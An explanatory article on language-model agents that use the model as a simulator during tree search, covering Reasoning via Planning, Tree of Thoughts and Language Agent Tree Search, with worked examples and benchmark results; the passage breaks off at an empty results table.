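# Language-model agents that use the model as a simulator during search

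## What does it mean to use a language model as a simulator?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as buying something on a website, rearranging blocks in a puzzle or working through a mathematics problem. The model only turns text, and in some models images, into more text. An ordinary program around it, called the scaffold, does everything else, which includes building the prompts, reading the replies and carrying out the actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this program the "harness" and describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

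A language model serves as a simulator of the environment when the scaffold asks it to predict what would happen if the agent took a given action. The scaffold collects these predictions for several actions and compares them before acting. The simplest scaffold instead shows the model the current situation and carries out whatever action it returns. This is a reactive agent, and many agents still work largely this way, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026).

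### One action out of three

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the design with a web page on which an agent has three plausible moves: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. The scaffold has already obtained these candidates from the model. For each one, it sends the model a screenshot and the action and asks it to describe how the page would change. It then prompts the model to score how far the described result would advance the user's task. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the scaffold clicks it without trying the other two moves on the real site. Once the new page has loaded, the scaffold repeats the procedure.

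A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the current web page. An *action*, such as a click or a typed word, changes one state into the next, and that change is called a *transition*. The *policy* proposes actions in a given state. The *simulator*, which papers often call a world model, takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state. The *evaluator*, which papers also call a value function or reward model, scores a state, a step or a whole path. In a *rollout*, the policy proposes an action and the simulator predicts the next state, then they repeat this from each predicted state up to a chosen depth.

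In symbols, the policy is p(a | s), the probability of proposing action a in state s. The simulator is p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the state and the action. If V(s′) is the evaluator's score for a next state, then looking one step ahead means choosing the action a with the largest value of

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This is the average score of the action's outcomes, weighted by how probable the simulator makes each one. Nobody can compute that sum over every possible web page, so the scaffold samples a few predictions and averages their scores. If three predictions for the same click score 1, 0.5 and 0, the click is worth 0.5.

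Calling the page the state is slightly inaccurate. A shop's website also has a database behind it, with stock levels and account details that affect what a click does but that the agent never sees. Strictly speaking, the screenshot is an observation of the state, so Gu and colleagues define their simulator over observations. The distinction doesn't matter for most purposes, but because the database is hidden, even a very good simulator of web pages must sometimes guess what a click will do.

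One language model can act as the policy, the simulator and the evaluator, with the same weights but a different prompt for each role. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, write the policy as p(a | s, c) and the simulator as p(s′ | s, a, c′), where c and c′ are the prompts. The evaluator uses a third prompt. A rollout alternates between the policy and simulator prompts, so it needs no prompt of its own.

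The prompts that Gu and colleagues publish give the proposal, simulation and evaluation steps different information. The proposal prompt contains the user's objective, the page and a list of permitted actions. The simulator prompt contains the page, any changes predicted so far and the next operation, and it instructs the model to predict only the resulting changes. It omits the user's objective, which fits the notation p(s′ | s, a). That notation has no term for the goal because what a button does should not depend on what the user wants. The evaluator's prompt includes the objective again, along with a warning that the predicted changes may not be faithful to the real website and that an unreasonable prediction is probably a failure.

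Using the model as a simulator takes more queries. With one prediction and one score per candidate, the three-way choice above takes at least seven (one to propose, three to predict, three to score), while a reactive agent uses one.

### A working test

Authors use "world model", "planning" and "simulation" for programs that do quite different things, so this section defines a simulator only by how the program runs. A language model acts as a simulator when the scaffold gives it a state and an action, it returns a predicted outcome, and the agent's choice of action depends on that prediction before the agent acts. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call the role of such a model "explicitly counterfactual", meaning that it predicts how the situation would change if the agent acted in a certain way. This definition doesn't settle whether the resulting agent is "model-based",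 because definitions of that term differ.

In *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025), a search program can obtain the next state by querying a language model, executing the action for real, or applying a fixed rule such as joining two pieces of text.

In search with real interaction, the program executes an action in the actual environment, looks at the result, then resets the environment and tries another branch. The outcomes are real, which is a large advantage, but the program must be able to undo its actions. Gu and colleagues point out that the web often doesn't allow this. Submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings all have lasting effects.

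Programs for reasoning tasks usually produce the next state by joining text. The state s is the problem plus the thoughts written so far, the action a is the next thought, and the next state s′ is the text with that thought added. Because s and a allow only one s′, a line of ordinary code can produce it, and the model doesn't need to predict it. Such a program can search a large tree of partial solutions, using the model as policy and evaluator, without a simulator.

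The test also requires a predicted outcome that the choice can depend on. This rules out plain re-ranking, in which the model proposes several actions and then scores the actions alone. An evaluator that rates "click Electronics" above "click Office Products" may well draw on some expectation of what each link leads to, but the scaffold never receives predicted outcomes that it could compare.

A forecast must also come before a decision to influence it, because language models write from left to right. Li gives the example of a 2023 system by Xie and colleagues in which the model writes an action and then the further steps it might lead to. Those steps have no effect on the action, although they look like foresight.

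Agents that predict outcomes and then choose an action within a single reply are harder to classify. Li and colleagues describe agents trained to predict the next state for several candidate actions in their own reasoning and then choose one. The choice does seem to depend on the predictions. But the scaffold makes no separate query for them, so it has no predicted outcome to score, check or replace. These agents don't meet the test as worded, though someone who cares more about what the model computes than about how the surrounding program runs could reasonably include them.

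If a language model writes a program, say in Python, that computes the transitions of a game, the program is the simulator rather than the language model. A scaffold can also use a language model's predictions only as a veto, holding back an action if the predicted result looks bad. This counts as using the model as a simulator, because the prediction decides whether the action goes ahead.

### Monte Carlo tree search

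Comparing immediate outcomes works when good moves look good at once, but often they don't, and the agent has to consider sequences of moves. The number of sequences grows quickly. With three actions in every state, there are 27 sequences of three steps and 729 of six. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) allocates a limited number of trials across the tree of possible sequences. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied its best-known selection rule the same year.

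Each node of the tree is a state and each branch an action. For every branch the program keeps a count of visits and a running value Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward of taking action a in state s. One trial has four phases:

1. *Selection.* The program starts at the root, which is the current state, and moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level by the rule below, until it reaches a node without children.
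2. *Expansion.* At that node the policy proposes a few actions. The simulator predicts the state that each one leads to, and these states become new children.
3. *Simulation.* From a new child the program plays on to an end point, usually with some cheap way of picking actions, and so produces a rollout. Full rollouts are expensive with language models, and some recent systems put an estimated value in their place, as *GLIDE* (2026), a paper on evaluating such agents, notes.
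4. *Back-propagation.* The reward travels back up the path. In the standard version each branch on the path adds one to its visit count and updates Q to the new average.

The program repeats these phases until its budget runs out. It can then follow the branches with the highest Q, take the path that earned the most reward, or take the path that ends in the most-visited leaf. Hao and colleagues mention all three and report that the path with the most reward often worked best.

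The selection rule has to settle a conflict between returning to branches that have done well and trying branches about which the program has little information. It picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(child) ),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the current node, N(child) the number of visits to the child that the action leads to, and w a weight that the designer sets. The square root is a bonus for neglect. It shrinks as a child collects visits and grows slowly while the trials go elsewhere.

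Suppose w = 1 and a node with 10 visits has two children. The first has Q = 0.6 after 8 visits, so its total is 0.6 + √(2.30 / 8), or about 1.14. The second has Q = 0.5 after 2 visits, so its total is 0.5 + √(2.30 / 2), or about 1.57. The search therefore tries the second child next, despite its lower average.

Suppose that trial returns a reward of 0.2. The sibling's average drops to 0.4 over 3 visits and its total to about 1.29, which is still above the favourite's 1.15, so the search tries the sibling again. If that trial returns 0, the sibling's average falls to 0.3 over 4 visits and its total to 1.09. The favourite's bonus has grown in the meantime, bringing its total to 1.16, so it gets the next trial. With the weight w below about 0.19, the search would have stayed with the favourite from the start.

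The textbook version tries every child once before comparing any, because a child with no visits would have an infinite bonus. This takes a lot of compute when each trial requires a series of model queries, so Hao and colleagues instead give an unvisited child a quick provisional score. Another variant, which Li describes, multiplies the bonus by the policy's probability for the action, so the search tries less probable actions later.

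Q is mathematically guaranteed to converge on the optimal values if the search explores every action infinitely often. Hao and colleagues ran only 10 or 20 trials per problem in their main block-stacking experiments, so the guarantee says little about their results. More fundamentally, the values are optimal only for the environment in which the trials take place. If the simulator predicts that a link leads to the checkout when it actually leads to a help page, further trials will refine the link's value without correcting that mistake.

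The word "simulation" in the third phase can also mislead, because an agent can use MCTS without using its language model as a simulator. MCTS needs a source of next states, and it works the same way whether they come from the rules of chess, a real website that the program resets after each trial, or a language model's predictions.

### From learned models to language models

Planning with a model of the environment is much older than language models. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture (1991), an agent learned such a model from experience and practised on simulated transitions in between real ones. AlphaZero (2017), DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, was given the rules, and its tree search ran over positions that followed from them exactly. MuZero (2020) kept the tree search but learned its model, a network that predicted the rewards, values and likely moves the search needed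 without reproducing the board itself. Dreamer, from about the same time, learned a compact numerical model from images and trained its policy on rollouts inside that model. Hu and Shu (2023) note in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* that chess and Go have perfect models, while most real problems have uncertain dynamics that nobody can write down in full.

A pretrained language model can predict transitions using what its training text happened to contain about websites, kitchens or arithmetic, whereas MuZero had to learn each game from experience of that game. A few worked examples in a prompt can be enough to get predictions out of the model, which makes simulation possible where no one has collected any transitions. The training text also limits what the model can simulate. Li remarks that a model might use common sense to predict what happens when someone turns on a tap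 over a sealed sink, but that it cannot reproduce the contents of a private database or information newer than its training.

A language model also makes its predictions in text, whereas MuZero and Dreamer predict arrays of numbers that mean little to a reader. In the examples that Hao and colleagues use, a language model that receives a layout of blocks and the action "Pick up the brown block" answers that the hand is now holding the brown block and that the block is no longer on the table. A person can read that, and the scaffold can edit it, check it against a rule or paste it into the next prompt. But text is less exact than a chess position, which is either correct or not. Li and colleagues observe that textual predictions rarely have a single right answer and must be judged by meaning. A description of a web page can be accurate in nearly every respect and still leave out the button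 the agent needs.

Using the same language model in several roles can let its errors go unnoticed. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game were separate from the learned parts, so an overconfident policy could not put an illegal position into the search tree. When one language model proposes an action, predicts the result and scores it, a false assumption about how a site works may affect all three steps, and the agent has no outside check on it until it clicks on the real site. The warning in Gu and colleagues' evaluator prompt is meant to catch such errors earlier, but a model that found a prediction plausible enough to write may well find it plausible again when scoring it.

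## How does Reasoning via Planning search through imagined states?

Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Hao and colleagues presented at EMNLP in December 2023, is the clearest early case of a language model serving as a simulator. One frozen model is both policy and simulator. The scaffold runs the whole tree search on the model's replies, without acting in a real environment, and then returns a finished plan or solution.

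The usual alternative at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before its answer. On a block-stacking problem, the model lists moves without describing where the blocks are after each one. Hu and Shu link this omission to the inconsistent plans that models often wrote, including moves that lead to impossible arrangements. A RAP trace alternates states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on), so every move starts from a written description of the current situation.

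### States and actions in three domains

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle with a few coloured blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A state is a list of conditions, such as "the red block is clear" (nothing lies on top of it) or "the hand is empty". The four kinds of action are picking up a block from the table, unstacking it from another block, putting it down, and stacking it on another block.

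For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the state is the set of values worked out so far and an action is the next sub-question. In one of the prompt's worked examples, three fireflies are dancing, "four less than a dozen" join them and two fly away. The first action asks how many joined, and the predicted next state adds the answer, 8. The second action asks how many remained, and the answer is 3 + 8 − 2 = 9. The model uses the same prompt to propose actions and predict states, writing an action when the text ends with a question label and the next state when it ends with an answer label.

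The third domain is logic, with problems from the PrOntoQA dataset. The state is the one fact under consideration, and an action is the choice of a rule to apply to it. Suppose the problem is to decide whether Stella, a butterfly, is six-legged. The rule that every butterfly is a lepidopteran turns "Stella is a butterfly" into "Stella is a lepidopteran", and another rule then gives "Stella is an insect". Two rules now apply. "Insects are six-legged" finishes the proof, while "Insects are arthropods" leads to invertebrates and animals but never shows whether Stella is six-legged. A program that has applied the arthropod rule needs a way to go back and apply the other one.

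"Simulation" fits the block puzzle better than the other two, since answering an arithmetic question doesn't change anything in a world. In mathematics the model still has to predict the answer, because the sub-question doesn't contain it. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group RAP with methods whose environment is the growing text and whose actions each lead to exactly one next state. RAP fits poorly in that group because its scaffold asks the model the same sub-question several times and measures how often the answers agree, which would be pointless if the question fixed the answer. In *LLM Reasoners*, a software library and comparison from the group that built RAP, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024) list RAP's next state as a sample from the language model, and the state in chain of thought as only the steps already written.

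### How the scaffold scores a step

The search needs a score for every step. Hao and colleagues describe four ways to compute this score and use a different combination of them in each domain.

The first is the likelihood of the action, the log probability that the model assigns to a move given the current state and some solved examples. This suits Blocksworld, where every move is a short set phrase. In mathematics, the same sub-question can be worded in many ways, and its probability depends partly on the wording. Even in Blocksworld, the likelihood is a good guide mainly when the goal is a few steps away.

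When the prediction of the next state is in doubt, the scaffold can sample that state several times and score the step by the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples predict that eight fireflies joined, the step scores 0.7. High agreement usually indicates a reliable step, but a step where the model makes the same error every time also scores 1.

For self-evaluation, the scaffold asks the model whether the reasoning step is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This makes sense when errors are easier to spot than to avoid, as in arithmetic. It helps less with block-stacking problems, because the quality of a move may depend on what happens several moves later.

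The last kind of reward is a task heuristic, a scoring rule that the designers write by hand. In Blocksworld, a program compares the predicted arrangement of blocks with the goal and gives a higher reward if the arrangement meets more of the goal conditions. An arrangement that meets all of them receives a reward so large that the search is certain to choose the plan that produces it.

Blocksworld uses the likelihood and the heuristic together, and the logic problems use self-evaluation alone. In mathematics the scaffold combines self-evaluation r₁, which here asks whether the sub-question is useful, with agreement r₂:

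r = r₁^α · r₂^(1−α).

With α = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a combined score of 0.6. Because the two scores are multiplied, a sub-question needs both to be high to get a high combined score. For example, a useful question gets a low combined score if the model answers it differently every time.

### One trial of the search

RAP runs the four phases of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with some changes, most of which save queries. The tree contains only the agent's own actions. MCTS first became known in Go, where it must account for an opponent's replies. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the version for language models drops the opponent.

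*Selection* and *expansion* work as described in the previous section, except that the program also scores each new action when adding it to the tree. Math problems have too many possible sub-questions to list, so the model samples a fixed number of them. If the selected state already ends a chain of reasoning, the program skips expansion.

In the *simulation* phase, the program repeats the expansion step at each new state and follows the candidate with the highest immediate reward, until it reaches an end state or a depth limit. Hao and colleagues chose this greedy rule over the random moves often used in textbook rollouts because it is simpler and less noisy. During this phase, they also leave out rewards that take a lot of computation, such as agreement among samples. Their pseudocode stores the states predicted during a rollout so that later trials can explore those branches.

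For *back-propagation* in mathematics and logic, RAP replaces the usual average over trials with

Q(s_t, a_t) = max avg(r_t, …, r_l).

The program averages the rewards along each path found so far that continues from the action, from step t to the path's last step l, and keeps the highest average. Averaging prevents long chains from scoring higher just because they contain more rewards. A chain with rewards of 0.7 and 0.7 scores higher than one with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, although the second has the larger sum. Taking the maximum across paths is reasonable when there is no opponent, because one good continuation is enough to make an action worthwhile. But if the model overrates a bad path, later trials can't lower that value, whereas averaging across the paths would gradually correct it.

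After its last trial, the program usually returns the path with the highest reward. In math problems only the final number matters, so the program can instead combine the answers from different trials. This variant, RAP-Aggregation, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 48.6% to 51.6%. It doesn't apply to Blocksworld or logic, which require a complete plan or proof.

### A wrong first move and a recovery

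Hao and colleagues show a Blocksworld problem in which the model begins by putting the orange block on the red one, which meets one goal condition but blocks the other. The same mistake is possible in a smaller, invented problem. Red, orange and yellow blocks start on the table, and the goal is to have red on yellow and orange on red. The search can go up to four moves deep.

| Move | First trial | Goal conditions met | Later trial | Goal conditions met |
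|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up orange | 0 | Pick up red | 0 |
| 2 | Stack orange on red | 1 | Stack red on yellow | 1 |
| 3 | Pick up yellow | 1 | Pick up orange | 1 |
| 4 | Put down yellow | 1 | Stack orange on red | 2 |

In the first trial, three moves are possible, one for each block. The model predicts the result of each, and none meets a goal condition, so the search picks the move with the highest likelihood under the model. Suppose that move is "pick up orange". Stacking orange on red then meets a condition and earns a reward, but red can't be moved while orange is on top of it. The last two moves of the rollout involve the yellow block, and the rollout stops at the depth limit with one of the two conditions met. By then the model has made ten state predictions (three, three, two and two), because it predicts the result of every possible move at each step.

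"Pick up orange" now has a middling value, and the search may try it once or twice more. Eventually the bonus for rarely tried actions leads the search to choose the red block, and that path reaches an arrangement that meets both conditions. The program uses the very large reward to update the values of the earlier steps on the path, then returns this plan.

The table also shows why the agent has to look so far ahead. Both paths have the same goal counts for the first three moves (0, 1, 1) and differ only at the fourth, so an agent that compared immediate outcomes would have no reason to start with the red block. A chain of thought that started with the orange block could not undo that choice, because the model writes the plan once from left to right. In the published case, chain of thought made this mistake. RAP also made it in its first trials, then tried other paths and found a plan that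 worked.

The wording of the scaffold's prompts also helped in that case. To score a move, the scaffold presents the predicted arrangement as the start of a new problem and leaves out the moves that led there. Halfway through a four-move problem, the model is therefore given an easier two-move problem.

### What the program does in Blocksworld

In this domain, ordinary code lists the moves that the rules allow in the current arrangement. The language model scores how likely each move is and predicts what each would change. Code then updates the state by removing the conditions that no longer hold and adding the new ones, and counts how many goal conditions the result meets.

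The prediction prompt contains the complete rules of the puzzle and worked examples of the same kind of move, so the model only has to apply a stated rule by following a pattern. This is much easier than recalling from its training how objects behave. Code that can list the legal moves in Blocksworld would need only a few more lines to compute their results exactly. The experiment therefore shows that a search can run on a language model's predictions, but in a domain that didn't need them. The mathematics and logic problems rely on the model much more, since it proposes the steps, predicts their results and supplies the scores.

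The code can't fully protect the search from a bad prediction either. If the model predicts the wrong position for a block, the program lists the legal moves and counts the goal conditions met in that mistaken arrangement. A plan can then look complete during the search but fail with real blocks.

### The Blocksworld results

Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, on 201 problems with at most five blocks. They grouped the problems by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. The chain-of-thought baselines received four solved examples and wrote out a plan. The table gives the share of problems solved.

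| Method | 2 moves (30 problems) | 4 moves (57 problems) | 6 moves (114 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The same, ten plans, any one correct | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 trials | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 trials | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

LLaMA-33B does much better with RAP, and extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. The second row counts a problem as solved if any of ten sampled plans is correct, yet chain of thought still fails on nearly everything beyond two moves. RAP is scored on a single plan. However, RAP also uses the list of legal moves and the goal count, which the baseline lacks. The goal count doesn't give away the answer, since every problem states its goal, but few tasks outside puzzles let a program measure progress so easily. In one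 of the paper's ablations, removing the goal count cut the success rate from 0.88 to 0.46.

The paper's headline claim is that LLaMA-33B with RAP beats GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, by 33% in relative terms. This compares averages over all 201 problems, which are about 0.64 for RAP and 0.48 for GPT-4 when each column is weighted by its number of problems. The advantage comes almost entirely from the easier problems. RAP solves about 15 more two-move problems than GPT-4 and about 14 more four-move problems, but only about two more of the 114 that need six moves. With 10 trials, RAP scores 0.26 on the six-move problems, well below GPT-4's 0.40.

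GPT-4 also had only one attempt at writing a plan, with no search and no list of legal moves. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much GPT-4 would have gained from the scaffold that the weaker model used.

Doubling the number of trials made little difference on four-move problems but a large difference on six-move problems. Five blocks allow at most five legal moves at each step, so there are at most 5⁶, or 15,625, six-move sequences. Twenty trials cover a tiny part of these, so the rewards must steer the search well for it to find a plan 42% of the time.

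### Longer problems and a stronger model

In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues used Llama-2 70B, a larger and newer model, on the full Blocksworld set of 602 problems, some of which need 12 moves. RAP had 10 trials per problem. The solved examples in the prompt needed the same number of moves as the test problem in the "easy" setting, and came at random from the whole set in the "hard" setting.

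| Setting and method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves | 8 moves | 10 moves | 12 moves | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, chain of thought | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Easy, RAP | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Hard, chain of thought | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Hard, RAP | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

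The hard setting better reflects ordinary use, because someone with a new problem doesn't know how many moves it needs. RAP still solves about half the problems in this setting, ten times the share that chain of thought solves. Its success rate is steady for problems of up to six moves, then drops quickly to 0.09 at twelve. RAP's success rates in the two settings are almost equal at six moves but differ widely at two and at twelve, so the choice of examples seems to matter most when a problem is much shorter or longer than average.

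That sensitivity also affects the search itself, because each predicted state starts a shorter problem as RAP goes deeper, while the solved examples in the prompt keep their full length. For this experiment, the scaffold therefore shortened the examples as the tree deepened by cutting their opening moves. This improved the results significantly, especially on complex problems. The gain over the first experiment may therefore come from this prompting technique as well as from the stronger model.

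*LLM Reasoners* (2024) compared RAP with Tree of Thoughts, another search method, on the same language model. Each method could explore up to ten chains of reasoning, and a Blocksworld simulator checked the finished plans. RAP solved 51% of the problems. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over written steps without predicting states, solved 9% or 8% depending on its search order, and chain of thought solved 5%. Hao and colleagues attribute RAP's advantage to its explicit world model, which means the language model doesn't have to work out the current arrangement of blocks from a long list of past moves. This is plausible, but predicted states also make rewards such as the goal count possible, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

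RAP gained much less on the other five tasks, which had no objects to keep track of. It beat the best alternative by at most five points on two sets of mathematics problems and tied on an arithmetic puzzle. In logic, it produced correct proofs for 59% of the problems, against 58% for chain of thought. The original experiment, which used LLaMA-33B and twice as many trials, had found a wider gap, 78.8% against 64.8%. On commonsense yes-or-no questions, RAP was right about as often as the other methods, but an automatic grader built on GPT-4 found the most errors in its reasoning. The prompts that split each question into sub-questions had encouraged the model to add unnecessary details, some of them false.

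## What is simulated in Tree of Thoughts and in Language Agent Tree Search?

Reasoning via Planning (RAP), Tree of Thoughts (ToT) and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) all grow a tree of possible steps and have a language model score the branches, but they get the next state in different ways. RAP has the model predict it. ToT mostly adds the model's latest step to the text written so far. In tasks that have an environment, LATS carries out the action and records what happens. Surveys often group the three methods together despite this difference. Wei and colleagues, for example, put RAP and LATS in the same row of a guide for practitioners and label both "World-model tree".

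### Searching over written steps

Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023 for problems where one bad early step ruins the rest of the solution. The user first chooses the size of a "thought", the unit of text that the search adds or discards. A thought should be short enough for the model to write several different ones, and long enough for the model to judge whether it helps. For example, a thought is one word in a crossword and a plan for the whole text in a creative-writing task.

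In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with the four basic operations to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A thought is one line of arithmetic, and every solution takes three operations, so the tree is three levels deep.

The scaffold starts with a proposal prompt, which shows the model an example and asks for possible next steps from the current numbers. Each line of the reply gives an operation and the numbers that remain:

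- 4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13)
- 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6, 9, 13)
- 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)

The scaffold then uses a second prompt to check whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and the model outputs "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold runs this prompt three times for each candidate, converts the labels to numbers and combines them into a score. 10, 13 and 13 should get a low score because no combination of them makes 24. The other two sets can make 24, although the model may fail to find the right combination and output "maybe".

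For this game, ToT uses breadth-first search, which advances one level at a time, and keeps only the best b states at each level, where b is the beam width. With b = 5, the scaffold prompts the model for next steps from each of the five states, scores all the results and again keeps five. If the state with 6, 9 and 13 survives the first round, the second might produce 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9 and cannot make 24, and 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. The next step, 4 × 6 = 24, finishes the game. The search never returns to a dropped state, so it can miss the solution if the model wrongly rates a state "impossible".

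The crosswords use depth-first search instead. The program fills in the most promising word, then the next, until the evaluator judges that some remaining clue no longer fits the letters in the grid. The program then goes back to an earlier grid and tries another word. Going back is easy because the program only has to reload text. ToT got 60% of the words right, compared with less than 16% for chain of thought, but completed only 4 of the 20 grids.

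### A small prediction inside the proposal

For crosswords and creative writing, ordinary code produces the next state by adding the new word or passage to the old text. In the Game of 24, the model itself writes the numbers that remain after each operation, such as "left: 6, 9, 13", and the scaffold passes them to the evaluator and to the next proposal prompt. If the model wrote "left: 6, 9, 10" by mistake, the search would continue with numbers that the player doesn't have.

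This is a state prediction, and the choice of step depends on it. But the model gives the operation and its result in the same reply. Unlike RAP, the scaffold never prompts the model to predict the result of a given operation, so this is a borderline case under the working test from the first section. The prediction is also very easy, since a line of code could replace the two numbers in the list with the result of the operation.

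The evaluator looks further ahead. The examples in its prompt work through a few combinations before giving a label. For 4, 4 and 10, the model might calculate that 4 + 4 + 10 = 18, then that (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, and end with "sure". The model has simulated the rest of the game, but the scaffold keeps only the label, so it can't add the intermediate positions to the tree or check them. When the model can't find a solution quickly, it judges whether the numbers look far too large or too small, which involves no simulated moves.

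Yao and colleagues tested ToT with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4% |
| Chain of thought, most common answer of 100 | 9% |
| Chain of thought, 100 attempts, any one correct | 49% |
| ToT, beam width 1 | 45% |
| ToT, beam width 5 | 74% |

With a beam width of 1, the program keeps only one state at each level, so it is re-ranking one step at a time. It still solves eleven times as many games as a single chain of thought. Much of the gain therefore comes from comparing several steps before committing to one. About 60% of chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first operation. Keeping five states instead of one raises the success rate by another 29 percentage points.

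The game is also small enough for exhaustive search. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). There are at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 last steps, or 3,888 sequences in total. A short program can check them all almost instantly, whereas a language model has to generate text for each proposal and evaluation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that ToT makes running a model about 100 times as expensive.

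### Language Agent Tree Search acts before it scores

A search over written steps can draw only on what the model already knows. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) wanted to add information from an outside environment during the search. They started from ReAct, a reactive design in which a model alternates between written reasoning, an action and the resulting observation, and built a Monte Carlo tree search around it. Each node in the tree contains the task and all the actions and observations on the path to that node.

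One of their published prompts includes a shopping task that shows how the method works. The agent has to buy a dairy-free, apple variety pack of chips for less than $30 in WebShop, a simulated online store. LATS repeats six operations:

1. *Selection.* The program moves down the tree by the usual selection rule.
2. *Expansion.* The model proposes several actions, usually five, such as opening different products. The store carries out each one and returns the resulting page.
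3. *Evaluation.* The model reads the path, including the new page, and gives it a score.
4. *Simulation.* The program continues from the most promising child, acting and scoring at each step, until the agent buys something or reaches the depth limit.
5. *Back-propagation.* The store's reward for the purchase updates the average value of every node on the path.
6. *Reflection.* If the purchase was wrong, the model writes a note on what went wrong and what to try next. The program adds this note to later prompts for both the policy and the evaluator.

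In the example, the agent opens a variety pack of lentil chips and buys it, although the page lists the price as $100. The attempt fails. In its reflection, the agent notes that it exceeded its budget and suggests searching more broadly for variety packs, then checking the ingredients and price.

In the fourth operation of LATS, called simulation, the agent clicks through the store, which is itself a test environment, instead of predicting its pages. Zhou and colleagues write that LATS "does not require a world model", unlike RAP, which works only where the language model can predict states accurately. They also argue that querying an environment usually takes fewer resources than querying a language model for the same outcome.

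Each node's initial value combines two scores:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s).

LM(s) is the score the model gives after writing out an assessment of the path. SC(s) measures self-consistency and is higher when the model repeatedly proposes the same action from the same state. The weight λ is 0.8 for programming and shopping and 0.5 for question answering and the Game of 24. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and a page has an LM score of 0.9 and an SC score of 0.4. Its value is 0.80 when λ is 0.8 and 0.65 when λ is 0.5.

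Both ToT and LATS have a model score states, but LATS does this after the environment has returned an observation. An evaluator in ToT would have to guess what a product page contains. In LATS the price is in the prompt, although the model can still overlook it, as happened with the chips.

### What LATS needs instead of a simulator

A program that opens five products from one results page has to return to that page between attempts. Standard tree search avoids this by using a model of the environment, which can start from any state. Zhou and colleagues argue that many language tasks don't have this problem, because the program can restore any earlier step by copying the old text back into the prompt. This is true when the text is the whole state, as in a mathematics problem. On a website, copying the text back restores only what the model reads, not the earlier contents of the shopping basket.

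In its discussion of limitations, "Language Agent Tree Search" calls LATS "model-free" and acknowledges that it needs an environment that can return to earlier states. The paper describes this condition as easy to meet in many applications, such as programming, WebShop, text-based household tasks and some kinds of tool use.

LATS also has a reasoning-only version with no actions or observations. It builds on chain of thought and handles states much as ToT does. On 50 Game of 24 problems with GPT-3.5, this version solved 44%, compared with 40% for RAP, 20% for ToT and 8% for chain of thought. The difference between LATS and RAP is only two games. In a question-answering experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined the reasoning-only version with the one that acts. The agent first reasons from memory and consults Wikipedia only if that fails.

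### The programming and shopping results

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems. Each LATS action on these problems is a complete program, so there are no further steps to simulate and the scaffold skips the simulation operation. The language model first writes a few tests for the problem. The scaffold then runs each candidate program on these tests, and the reward is the share it passes. After eight rounds of up to five candidates, the scaffold submits the best one to the benchmark's real tests.

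LATS with GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of HumanEval problems at the first submission. RAP solved 63.1% and ToT 54.4%, but neither received test results, so the gap includes the benefit of running the code. Reflexion, which solved 68.1%, is a closer comparison because it also receives test results and writes notes on its failures, though it revises a single solution without a tree. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7%, a record at the time. Reflexion solved 91.0%, about three problems fewer, and GPT-4 alone solved 80.1%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS costs about 80 times as much to run on HumanEval as basic prompting.

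Programming suits this kind of search well because a function that fails a test usually has no lasting effects, so the scaffold can discard it and run the next one.

WebShop is a harder test, with more than a million real products. Its reward measures how many of the requested attributes the purchased item has. The table compares methods on 50 shopping requests. The score is the average reward out of 100, and a success is a purchase that meets every requirement.

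| Method | Score | Successes |
|---|---|---|
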